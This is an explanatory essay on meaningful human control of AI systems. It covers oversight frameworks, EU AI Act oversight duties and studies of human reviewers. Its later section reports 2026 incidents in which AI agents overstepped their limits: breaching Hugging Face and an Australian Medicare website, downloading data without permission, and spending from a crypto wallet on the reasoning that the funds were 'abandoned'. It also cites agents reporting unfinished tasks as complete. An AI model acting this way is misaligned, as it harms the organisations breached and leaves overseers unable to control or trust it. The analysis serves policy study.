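| **Traceable links.** The system's actions connect to people who know that they are responsible. | Records of who approved the software and its limits; interviews to find out whether those people expected to answer for it |

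The car in the scenario would probably do badly on compatible representations, because the advertising encourages drivers to expect too much and the car does not detect whether they are paying attention. It may also fail on responsibility, because the manufacturer relies on a driver to take over at any moment but cannot tell whether that driver is awake.

The bounded domain adapts the industry term "operational design domain", which means the set of conditions, such as certain roads and weather, for which engineers designed a driving system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits, because people ought not to do everything a tool makes possible. A hammer can injure someone, but its proper use is to drive nails. Kozlovski shows how this could settle the two awkward car journeys. The domain could forbid driving on lawns except in an emergency, and could instruct the car not to judge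 its passenger's destination. This is practical, but it moves the moral decision to whoever writes the domain, so an evaluator should also ask who wrote it.

Some researchers want to go further and measure control. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes an earlier method, developed with colleagues for automated driving, that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Calvert also concedes that the concept does not yet give engineers enough explicit guidance. Scores could help a manufacturer compare designs, but they would be misleading if they added up partial contributions, because five people who each understand a fifth of the car cannot replace one person who understands all of it and expects to answer for it.

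### Whether anyone can control a personal assistant

A car has roads, traffic rules and a destination. A personal AI assistant is an AI agent that might answer its user's letters, buy her plane tickets and negotiate her next employment contract, and no highway code covers all of that. Cavalcante Siebert is one of the four researchers who tried to apply the properties to such assistants, in a paper by Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*

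In Kuilman and colleagues' version of the requirements, users must know the assistant's duties and be able to understand and question what it is doing. The user or someone else must be able to observe its decisions and intervene, and the user must learn where its current actions will lead. Kuilman and colleagues find that meeting each requirement depends on choices that nobody has yet made.

One design choice is whether an assistant should serve only its user or also consider social welfare. An assistant that bargains hard for its user might accept a job that pays well but has no prospects. If everybody's assistant bargains like this, some people will end up worse off. Designers could require assistants to consider social welfare, but an assistant that does so may do badly when bargaining against one that doesn't, and its user could excuse a bad outcome as a contribution to the greater good.

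Designers also have to decide whether an assistant should follow its user's present wishes or the wishes she would have if she were better informed. Present wishes are easier to understand, but an assistant that follows them may keep her in poor routines. Following her better-informed wishes might serve her better, but she would find it hard to tell a clever choice from a mistake, and might accept a mistake because she assumes the assistant knows best. She becomes less able to intervene as the assistant's judgment diverges from her own.

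A personal assistant may also serve people other than its user. Kuilman and colleagues imagine one that leaves flights out of a user's travel plans because other people's preferences outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. Such an assistant may be under meaningful human control without being under the user's control. This is their most important point, and it follows directly from the original account, which requires only that some relevant person meets the tracing condition. A manager at the company that runs the assistant could meet it while the user has no say.

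Kuilman and colleagues conclude that designers cannot yet write firm requirements, because companies have been vague about what the assistants are for and users differ so much that any design will suit some better than others. They do not conclude that control is impossible.

The argument is convincing for an all-purpose assistant but weaker for narrower products. The makers of an agent that only books medical appointments can list its duties, and a designer could divide a broader assistant into separate domains, with strict rules for contracts and loose ones for birthday presents. An assistant could also take account of both present and idealised wishes by acting on what its user wants now and merely suggesting what she might prefer on reflection.

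Kozlovski identifies a problem that better design may not solve. Sometimes the reasons for two options make neither one better, but do not make them equal, as when someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. An assistant that ranked the two would have to invent a common scale. Some theorists think AI systems should not recommend either option in such cases. That would protect the user's choice, but Kozlovski thinks such cases are common, so the assistant could often make no recommendation.

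Kuilman and colleagues propose control as the standard, but they also ask what the assistants are supposed to achieve, and for whom. They point out that a washing machine is no improvement for someone who enjoys washing by hand if social pressure then forces her to stop. Designers cannot decide which reasons an assistant should track until they know what it is for. To that extent, control depends on a view of what would make people's lives better, which is the subject of human development.

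### Instructions that come before the action

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for one person to control an agent that acts too often for anyone to follow. It uses the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafts replies, and accepts or declines meetings. She would gain nothing from the agent if she approved each action, but she would notice harm too late if she only looked at totals.

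Over one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason. Together, however, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. No single decision was wrong, but the research leader would reject the pattern. Baum and colleagues argue that she can prevent such patterns only if the agent has her distal reasons, such as her commitment to her students, before it starts. They call the document that contains them a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, which in her case might look like this:

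- *Purposes*: keep correspondence moving, and put students before journalists when their requests clash.
- *Authorisation boundaries*: the agent may decline meetings but may not forward unpublished manuscripts.
- *Considerations*: confidentiality and the duty to supervise, for cases that no rule covers.
- *Escalation triggers*: ask her before refusing the same student twice.

The agent then acts within the agenda. She later inspects the record, finds what she forgot to say and revises the agenda. The triggers bring her back in at moments she chose in advance, so the method supplements live intervention. Baum and colleagues believe the method is compatible with the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires.

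Human control of a personal AI assistant has three technical requirements. The agenda must preserve reasons and exceptions, so that the assistant can set aside an instruction like "decline unsolicited media requests" when the journalist is an old collaborator. People must be able to compare the assistant's record with the agenda, and their revisions must take effect before the next round.

The method also addresses Veluwenkamp's worry that some normative reasons apply to everyone alike, in which case tracking them would not show whose control the system is under. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to a person's role. The research leader, for example, has a duty to supervise these students that other people do not have. They accept that this limits their account to cases where someone occupies such a role. It suits a professor or a nurse better than a person who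 lets an assistant organise her private life, because fewer established duties there fill the gaps in what she wrote.

They defend a view of responsibility called *strict answerability*. If the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way that nobody could have foreseen, the research leader still owes the people affected an explanation, even if she did everything right and deserves no blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to avoid at the time. They reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she wrote and revised the agenda to guard against that type of harm. If the software was also faulty, its provider is fully answerable too, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

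This ensures that somebody owes an answer, but she may not have a good one. The research leader can explain her agenda but may be unable to say why the agent chose as it did. Kozlovski describes a similar difficulty for a doctor whose AI system recommends one patient over another for an organ. If the only reason the system gives is the patient's age, she cannot justify the choice to the patient who was passed over. Baum and colleagues hold that a student still has a right to an answer when the leader cannot reconstruct how the agent reached its choice, but the student may get little more than an apology.

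Inspection is the other weak point. At thirty messages an hour around the clock, the agent would handle 5,040 a week, and the research leader would need fourteen hours to spend ten seconds on each. She will need summaries, probably from another AI system. Whoever selects the information then shapes her judgment, a problem Davidovic raised about commanders. Baum and colleagues admit that the work is demanding and that agendas and inspection records can become a show of control with little substance. They also leave out cases in which several people share an agent or several agents negotiate with each other, although a personal assistant that makes contracts will constantly deal with other people's assistants.

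They cite a live test of deployed agents that found eleven types of failure, including agents reporting a task as complete when it was not, and they judge that current systems do not appear to meet the three demands in any substantial sense. They argue that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet support it, organisations should defer deploying them. A hospital would therefore have to wait before letting an agent decide which patients to see first, though a research leader could still let one sort her newsletters.

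## Human oversight as a legal duty under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education, or if it belongs to certain regulated products under Annex I, such as some medical devices.

A supermarket chain might buy a program that scores job applicants and proposes whom to reject, with a recruiter confirming or reversing each proposal. The Act calls the company that makes the program its *provider* and the supermarket its *deployer*. The program is not autonomous in the strict sense, because the recruiter approves every decision, but the Act applies to systems with varying levels of autonomy. The recruiter's presence does not exempt the supermarket either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European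 Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, requires that oversight aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Control is therefore a means of reducing harm. This aim is narrower than human development, because a system can leave people's health, safety and rights intact without expanding what they are able to do or be.

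The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. They must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand its capacities and limits.** The recruiter should know, for instance, that the program handles part-time work badly, and should be able to spot unexpected results.
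- **Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 62 might be a rank among this month's applicants or a predicted chance of staying in the job.
- **Override it.** She can disregard or reverse the output in any particular case.
- **Stop it.** A stop button or similar procedure brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

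The requirement on automation bias is weaker than it may look, because a recruiter can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. More generally, Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on how courts might enforce effective oversight, reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system. On this reading, having a person present is not enough, but the article does not require her to override the system when it is wrong.

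A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If two people each confirm 30 percent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). But two people who see the same blurred image and the same high match score will tend to make the same mistakes, so they could both confirm close to 30 percent.

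The two-person rule also has a large exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

### Competent overseers and AI literacy

Overseers need to know when to stop the program, so Article 26 makes the deployer, here the supermarket, responsible for staffing. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", along with the necessary support. The supermarket must also monitor the program and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the program presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The supermarket remains free to organise its own staff, so Article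 26 sets no limit on how many applications one recruiter may review in an hour.

A separate duty concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. It covers all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots, and has applied since February 2025. The original wording, in the European Commission's *Article 4*, required providers and deployers to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The new text adds that no one has to guarantee a particular level for any individual. A&O Shearman (2026), a law firm, calls this an obligation of means, which requires organisations to make an effort but not to achieve a result.

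Lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. The digital-rights group EDRi counts it as a weakened safeguard in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). Once Article 26 applies, the loss is smaller for high-risk systems than for others, because that article still requires their overseers to be competent.

### When the duties apply

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules because, according to the European Parliament and Council, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

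| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight and deployer duties for uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight and deployer duties for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
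| Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

If a provider has put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design. This exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A private supermarket could therefore use a scoring program dating from November 2027 for years without any duty under Article 14 or Article 26. Public authorities can rely on the exemption only until August 2030.

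According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, only contracts can determine whether the human fallback actually works until late 2027. The supermarket can demand a working override from its supplier, but a rejected applicant is not a party to that contract.

### What counts as evidence of compliance

Providers and deployers will demonstrate compliance largely through documents. Providers must draw up technical documentation showing that their systems meet the requirements, though smaller companies may use a simplified form. Among the uses listed in Annex III, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems, so the maker of a hiring program assesses its own product. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, deployers need evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems.

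*AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, recommends recording the type, content and length of each training measure and who took part, but it requires no certificate or standard course. Even under the older, stricter wording, Spain's regulator AESIA stated in its guidance that organisations did not have to measure their employees' knowledge of AI.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with the duty. An auditor could use a checklist based on Article 14, confirming that the overseer has received adequate training and been told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is inexpensive, and the supermarket could probably pass quickly. Or researchers could observe overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene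 when necessary and correct the decisions that need correcting. That would measure whether oversight serves the purpose of Article 14, but it requires expertise, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test. Reasons to repeat it could include a software update, a change of staff or any long-term loss of skill.

A simple count of overrides would not be enough. Suppose the program makes 50 wrong proposals in 1,000 and the recruiter reverses 30 of them. If she also reverses 95 of the 950 correct ones, she ends up with 115 wrong decisions, 20 that she missed and 95 that she introduced. The program alone would have made 50. More generally, let *e* be the program's error rate, *h* the share of wrong proposals that she reverses and *f* the share of correct proposals that she reverses. She reduces the number of errors only if

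*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If the program has an error rate of 5 percent and the recruiter catches 60 percent of the errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if *f*, the share of correct decisions the recruiter wrongly reverses, stays below about 3.2 percent. The more accurate the program, the harder it is for a person to improve on it by reversing its decisions. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, although an unnecessary interview does much less harm than an unjust rejection.

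It also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which cannot all be satisfied at once, so an auditor may have no agreed list of errors to test the recruiter against. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding tests where its results are unclear. But a useless procedure can still produce clear checklist results, so it would be safer to decide on tests based on how much harm an undetected error could do.

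Neither method measures whether the people affected are better off. The recruiter might catch every error while the program, working as its makers intended, steers parents with career breaks away from the jobs they want.

Official guidance on these questions is incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk but leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines.

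### Do human reviewers correct algorithms?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, raised the main objection before the Act existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they relied on an ability to oversee algorithms that people had not been shown to have. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight made faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

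Later experiments support part of this criticism. In a randomised crossover study that *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The study shows that trained professionals can make mistakes by relying on a machine, which is the failure that Article 14 warns about. Because the figure is a share of errors, not of all diagnoses, it doesn't show that the clinicians would have done better without AI.

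Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found a more encouraging result in a much larger experiment. They worked with a selective US university that showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. Giving some applicants a falsely low score would have been unethical, so they built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different historical data. The models disagreed on the score of more than 70 percent of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

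If the officers had followed the scores, applicants who happened to get the higher score would have been admitted more often. Lee and colleagues found little evidence of this, even where the models disagreed a lot. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. The result suggests that experts with other information can avoid being swayed by an arbitrary score. It does not show that the officers corrected errors, because college admissions have no agreed right answer, and officers who ignored the score entirely would have produced the same result.

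Other studies that Lee and colleagues review differ on whether human judgment helps:

- Staff who screened calls about child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced a racial disparity. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percent between Black and white children in the rate of cases taken up, and the staff narrowed it to 9 percent.
- In another study of child-welfare screening, workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.
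- In Kentucky, judges could depart from a recommended default for bail that was based on risk scores. They departed from it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which increased the disparity in detention.
- In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

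The child-welfare workers and the admissions officers had information that the algorithm lacked, which may explain why they did fairly well. But the Kentucky judges also had the defendant in front of them, so extra information is evidently not enough, and how people use it matters too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they were better at picking out the relevant signals. Records of who attended a training course would not identify those judges.

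The review also cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. People may therefore ignore good advice as well as accept bad advice, or override it for reasons worse than the algorithm's. In an experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a score did not improve participants' accuracy and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

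These results do not establish whether human oversight works in general. Most come from the United States and concern people who receive a single score and then decide. Oversight probably works less well for AI agents, where a person may have to follow hundreds of actions that no one asked her to approve. None of the studies tested overseers whom an organisation had trained and supported as Article 26 requires.

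### The case for keeping the duty

Even an overseer who misses many individual errors can be useful. Without Article 26, the supermarket could blame the program, and its provider could reply that the program only gives advice. The article requires the supermarket, as the deployer, to assign oversight to particular people and equip them for it. This partly meets the tracing condition, although the Act does not require the overseer to accept responsibility for the outcome. She could become a scapegoat, especially if her manager expects 400 decisions a day. But the supermarket must ensure that she has the necessary competence, authority and support, and naming her as the overseer is not enough to fulfil that duty.

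The power to stop a system is also more useful than the experiments suggest. Those experiments mostly test whether people notice one wrong recommendation among many, which is difficult. A recruiter would more easily notice that a hiring program had rejected every applicant from one town since its last update. She may need the stop function only once in five years, but without it the company would have to keep rejecting people or work out how to shut the program down.

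Authorities can also enforce the duty with fines of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. An inspector can check whether an override exists and whether the recruiter may use it without asking permission. It would be much harder to fine a supermarket on the grounds that local people had fewer real opportunities after it bought the program. As a legal standard, human control therefore has a considerable practical advantage over human development.

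*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) adds that oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and that people are more likely to trust an AI system when they know a human is involved. That trust is a doubtful benefit if the human rarely catches errors, because Green's worry about false reassurance then fully applies.

Testing the overseers, rather than removing them, would address that worry. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training that includes cases known to be wrong, an assurance that overriding the system will not count against staff whose employer measures their speed, and showing overseers the system's confidence and limits when they make a decision. The words "training", "authority" and "support" in Article 26 are broad enough to cover most of this, so the Commission could probably recommend such tests in its guidelines without new legislation.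 *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also calls for ways to evaluate whether oversight is effective, and warns that it cannot address every risk.

### Wider protection for the people affected

Some parts of the Act protect people whether or not an overseer does her job. The simplest are the bans in Article 5. Since 2 December 2026 they have covered AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and human supervision cannot make such a system lawful.

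The right to an explanation is more relevant to the rejected applicant. Under *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the supermarket tells an applicant that a two-year gap in her employment counted heavily against her, she can reply that she was caring for her father, or apply elsewhere with a better idea of what to explain. The explanation supports her agency in Sen's sense, but it does not entitle her to a new decision.

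The start date could also cause disputes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not change it. But lawmakers postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company might argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027. A court will probably have to settle the question.

The fundamental-rights impact assessment comes closest to the concerns of human development. Before first using a high-risk system, certain deployers must describe which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* says they must also describe their oversight measures and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the authority of the results. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers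 that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A public hospital that scored applicants for nursing jobs would have to carry out the assessment, but the supermarket using the same program would not.

Since the amendment, deployers may refer to relevant parts of an existing data-protection assessment instead of repeating them. EDRi warns that this could narrow the exercise to data-protection risks. For example, a hospital might carefully record who can see job applicants' files but pay little attention to which applicants no longer get interviews.

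Even a thorough assessment is mainly a forecast of harm. The hospital must update it when the facts in it change, but it does not have to follow applicants for a year and compare their prospects with those of earlier applicants. It also does not have to consider whether the program has opened nursing to anyone the old procedure overlooked.

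## AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 and the argument for putting control first

The AI Act's oversight duties assume that someone sees a decision and can question or stop it. In 2026, AI companies discovered, often months after the event, that their agents had done things nobody had authorised. These cases strengthened the argument that people must secure control over AI systems before pursuing their benefits.

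### What OpenAI disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then began reviewing what its other agents had done during training and testing. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described how the company would disclose misalignment, meaning that a model ignores its instructions or takes actions that its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted. The framework came with six reports. By mid-October there were 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

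Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June. OpenAI marked two of the four newest reports as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In the other, an agent that was looking up public data gained access to an organisation's internal systems and changed them. In a third report, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. The model's written reasoning included doubts about permission but ended by treating the money as "effectively abandoned".

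The best-documented case is the breach of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the website and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

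OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the breach. A spokesperson said the company had not known about it (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026), but that explains at most 54 days of the delay. For the other 29, OpenAI knew and was still investigating. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). Better monitoring could have shortened only the first period. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that the company had taken "way too long", and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for both the access and the response.

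The known damage was small. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it opened patients' records. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent at any time if it had known what the agent was doing. An evaluator who looked only at what Australians were able to do and be would have found no change between May and September, but one concerned with control would count those months as a serious failure because the next agent might reach something more important.

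OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had the same problem. According to Smalley and Greig, it revealed in July that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. These counts do not show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so 19 reports could mean that incidents are very rare or that the review missed most of them.

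### Why control might have to come first

The argument from these cases is that some harms are sudden and irreversible, and if nobody can stop a system that might cause one, no improvement in people's lives makes up for the risk. On this view, governments and companies must secure control before anything else. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the danger to the UN Security Council as AI moving so fast that people can no longer follow it or intervene.

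On a strict reading, putting control first means that nobody may trade control for benefits, however large. On a milder reading, control only has to come earlier, because it lets people correct their other mistakes. Suppose a city hands its clinics to an agent that turns out to make patients a little worse off every month. The harm will continue indefinitely unless people can stop the agent, in which case it will last until they notice and act. Supporters of human development can fully accept the milder reading, since it treats control as a means of protecting people's lives.

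Sudden harm also poses a problem for the argument for putting control first, because stopping an agent cannot undo an irreversible mistake. The risk of such harm is a stronger reason for people to limit in advance what an agent can reach than to rely on a supervisor with a stop button. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and cut off live internet access for models in training and evaluation.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue for a limit of this type in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). All four worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026. They rank systems by how much the AI model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then which tools to use, then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs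 new code. They argue that developers should stay below that level because a system free to run its own code beyond predefined constraints could override human control.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people increase with the control that users give up. They reached this conclusion by reviewing research and product marketing one value at a time, not by counting accidents, so it identifies ways in which agents could do harm without measuring how often they do. They also acknowledge benefits. An agent that guides a blind person through busy staircases could give its user more freedom, which is a gain in human development. They believe that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk, though this partly depends on the nature of human involvement. (Separate work by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi deals with overseers' own abilities.)

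In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) oppose systems that can develop their own objectives and have no responsible human oversight. The first of their 12 arguments is that such a system could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity's survival. They reject setting a date after which full autonomy would become acceptable, because some of their arguments would hold at any time.

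The Medicare agent does not clearly fit either definition. People had given it its task, and OpenAI had not authorised it to go where it went. A ban on fully autonomous agents might not have prevented the breach, because developers who believe they have built a limited system can be wrong about its limits.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is more relevant to an agent in that position. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the September draft ranks human control above a model's abilities, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. By that standard, the Medicare agent should have handed in an incomplete report on medical spending. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version from 2027. Writing a rule does not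 guarantee that a model will follow it. The code also ranks control only above finishing a task, which is a much weaker claim than ranking it above people's health or education, so it does not commit Microsoft to the strict reading.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand on 30 November 2026, calling for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" after which it could improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute was more cautious in the letter he quoted. It wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to speed up development, but called it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go (transcript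 published by the MP Liam Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's subjects. A duty to report incidents would address the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but did not tell Australia. The Prime Minister's Office also includes beneficial use of AI, so control is the proposal's first aim but not its only one.

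### What people lose when they lose control

These proposals mostly concern control over AI systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest. Control in this sense has four requirements:

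- **Goals.** People can set goals and change them later.
- **A working control loop.** They, or the systems they rely on, sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
- **Requisite variety.** They have enough capacity, including time and reach, to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- **Alignment.** The goals of each part fit well enough with the goals of the whole.

Each requirement can fail separately. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could still set goals and intervene, but it did not notice anything wrong for up to 54 days. Alignment also failed, because the agent pursued its research at the expense of the company's wider goals, which presumably include keeping its agents out of government servers.

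Chin and colleagues also argue that control always belongs to someone, whether a single person, a coordinated group or humanity as a whole. Suppose a pharmacist had asked an agent about medical spending and received an excellent answer based on data that the agent had no right to use. She was in control because she set a goal and achieved it. Services Australia, a group, had lost control over who could read its files, while humanity as a whole had lost very little control.

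People can also lose some control when AI agents do exactly what their operators want. Suppose many trading firms use such agents, and their combined trades make food prices swing so wildly that families cannot plan their shopping. People in general have then lost some control over their food supply, although each firm still controls its own agents. This could happen without an AI takeover or especially intelligent systems. Chin and colleagues argue that losses of this kind are already possible. They add that humanity might keep control of what it cares about even without direct control over AI systems.

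Control as Chin and colleagues define it is very close to what Sen calls agency, so putting control first would secure part of what supporters of human development want. But Sen is concerned with each person's freedom, while their definition applies to any person or body that can set goals, so a government whose goal is to silence its critics could fully satisfy it.

### Control by a few over everyone else

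The central objection to putting control first is that people can fully control an AI system and still use it to oppress others. Nguyen Anh Tuan, who heads the Boston Global Forum, a policy organisation, makes this objection in *Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026). The paper imagines a dictatorship that uses AI to identify dissent, censor speech and decide who may work or travel. The system never disobeys, and officials could halt it at any moment. It would do well on most tests of human control, yet the people living under it would be less free because it works. Nguyen argues that almost all current efforts deal with machines that act without authorisation, so a tyranny would be "in full compliance".

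Nguyen keeps the condition that an identifiable person must be able to limit, observe and stop the machine, and adds that this person's authority must come from the people subject to it, who can see how officials use it, challenge it and take it back. Nguyen does not conclude that people should have less control over machines, since an unstoppable surveillance system would not make the dissidents any safer.

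The two conditions are in tension, as Nguyen admits. To stop any agent anywhere, an authority needs extensive logs, constant monitoring and a way to link each action to an identity, and a dictator would want the same tools. Nguyen responds that independent bodies must be able to check these tools and that no single company, ministry or alliance may hold all of them.

Less control seems better in one case, where an AI system refuses an official's order to list the organisers of a protest and so keeps them safer. Nguyen could reply that the refusal should come from limits the public had set through its institutions, so that the official would lose control to other people rather than to the machine. This reply is convincing where such institutions exist, but under a dictatorship they do not, and the organisers would depend on whatever limits the developer had built in.

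Sharing control also takes time, which matters if the harm is sudden. In the UN weapons talks, one state could hold up a decision that needed everyone's consent. One possible arrangement would let any of several bodies halt a system but require them to agree before anyone restarts it or widens its powers. Stopping would be quick, and no body could direct the system alone. The drawback would be unnecessary halts, some for political reasons.

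Nguyen's objection shows that control cannot be the only goal. The dictatorship controls its machines, so any explanation of what is wrong there must refer to the freedoms of the people it governs. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes one of these freedoms, control over one's political environment.

### What users of agents mean by control

Sharing control is harder if people want different things from it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, studied two Reddit communities that became active on 30 January 2026. One is about OpenClaw, software for running an AI agent on one's own equipment, and the other is about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch. Shi and DiFranzo collected 698 discussion threads up to 6 February, used a statistical model to sort the threads' vocabulary into three topics, and gave each topic a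 theme.

| Theme | OpenClaw community | Moltbook community |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and oversight | 54.57% | 20.11% |
| Delegating tasks | 34.57% | 0.86% |
| Reliability and the risk of failure | 10.86% | 79.02% |

They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the two communities' shares of a theme and *m* is the average of the two, the divergence is the sum over all themes of

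½ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*).

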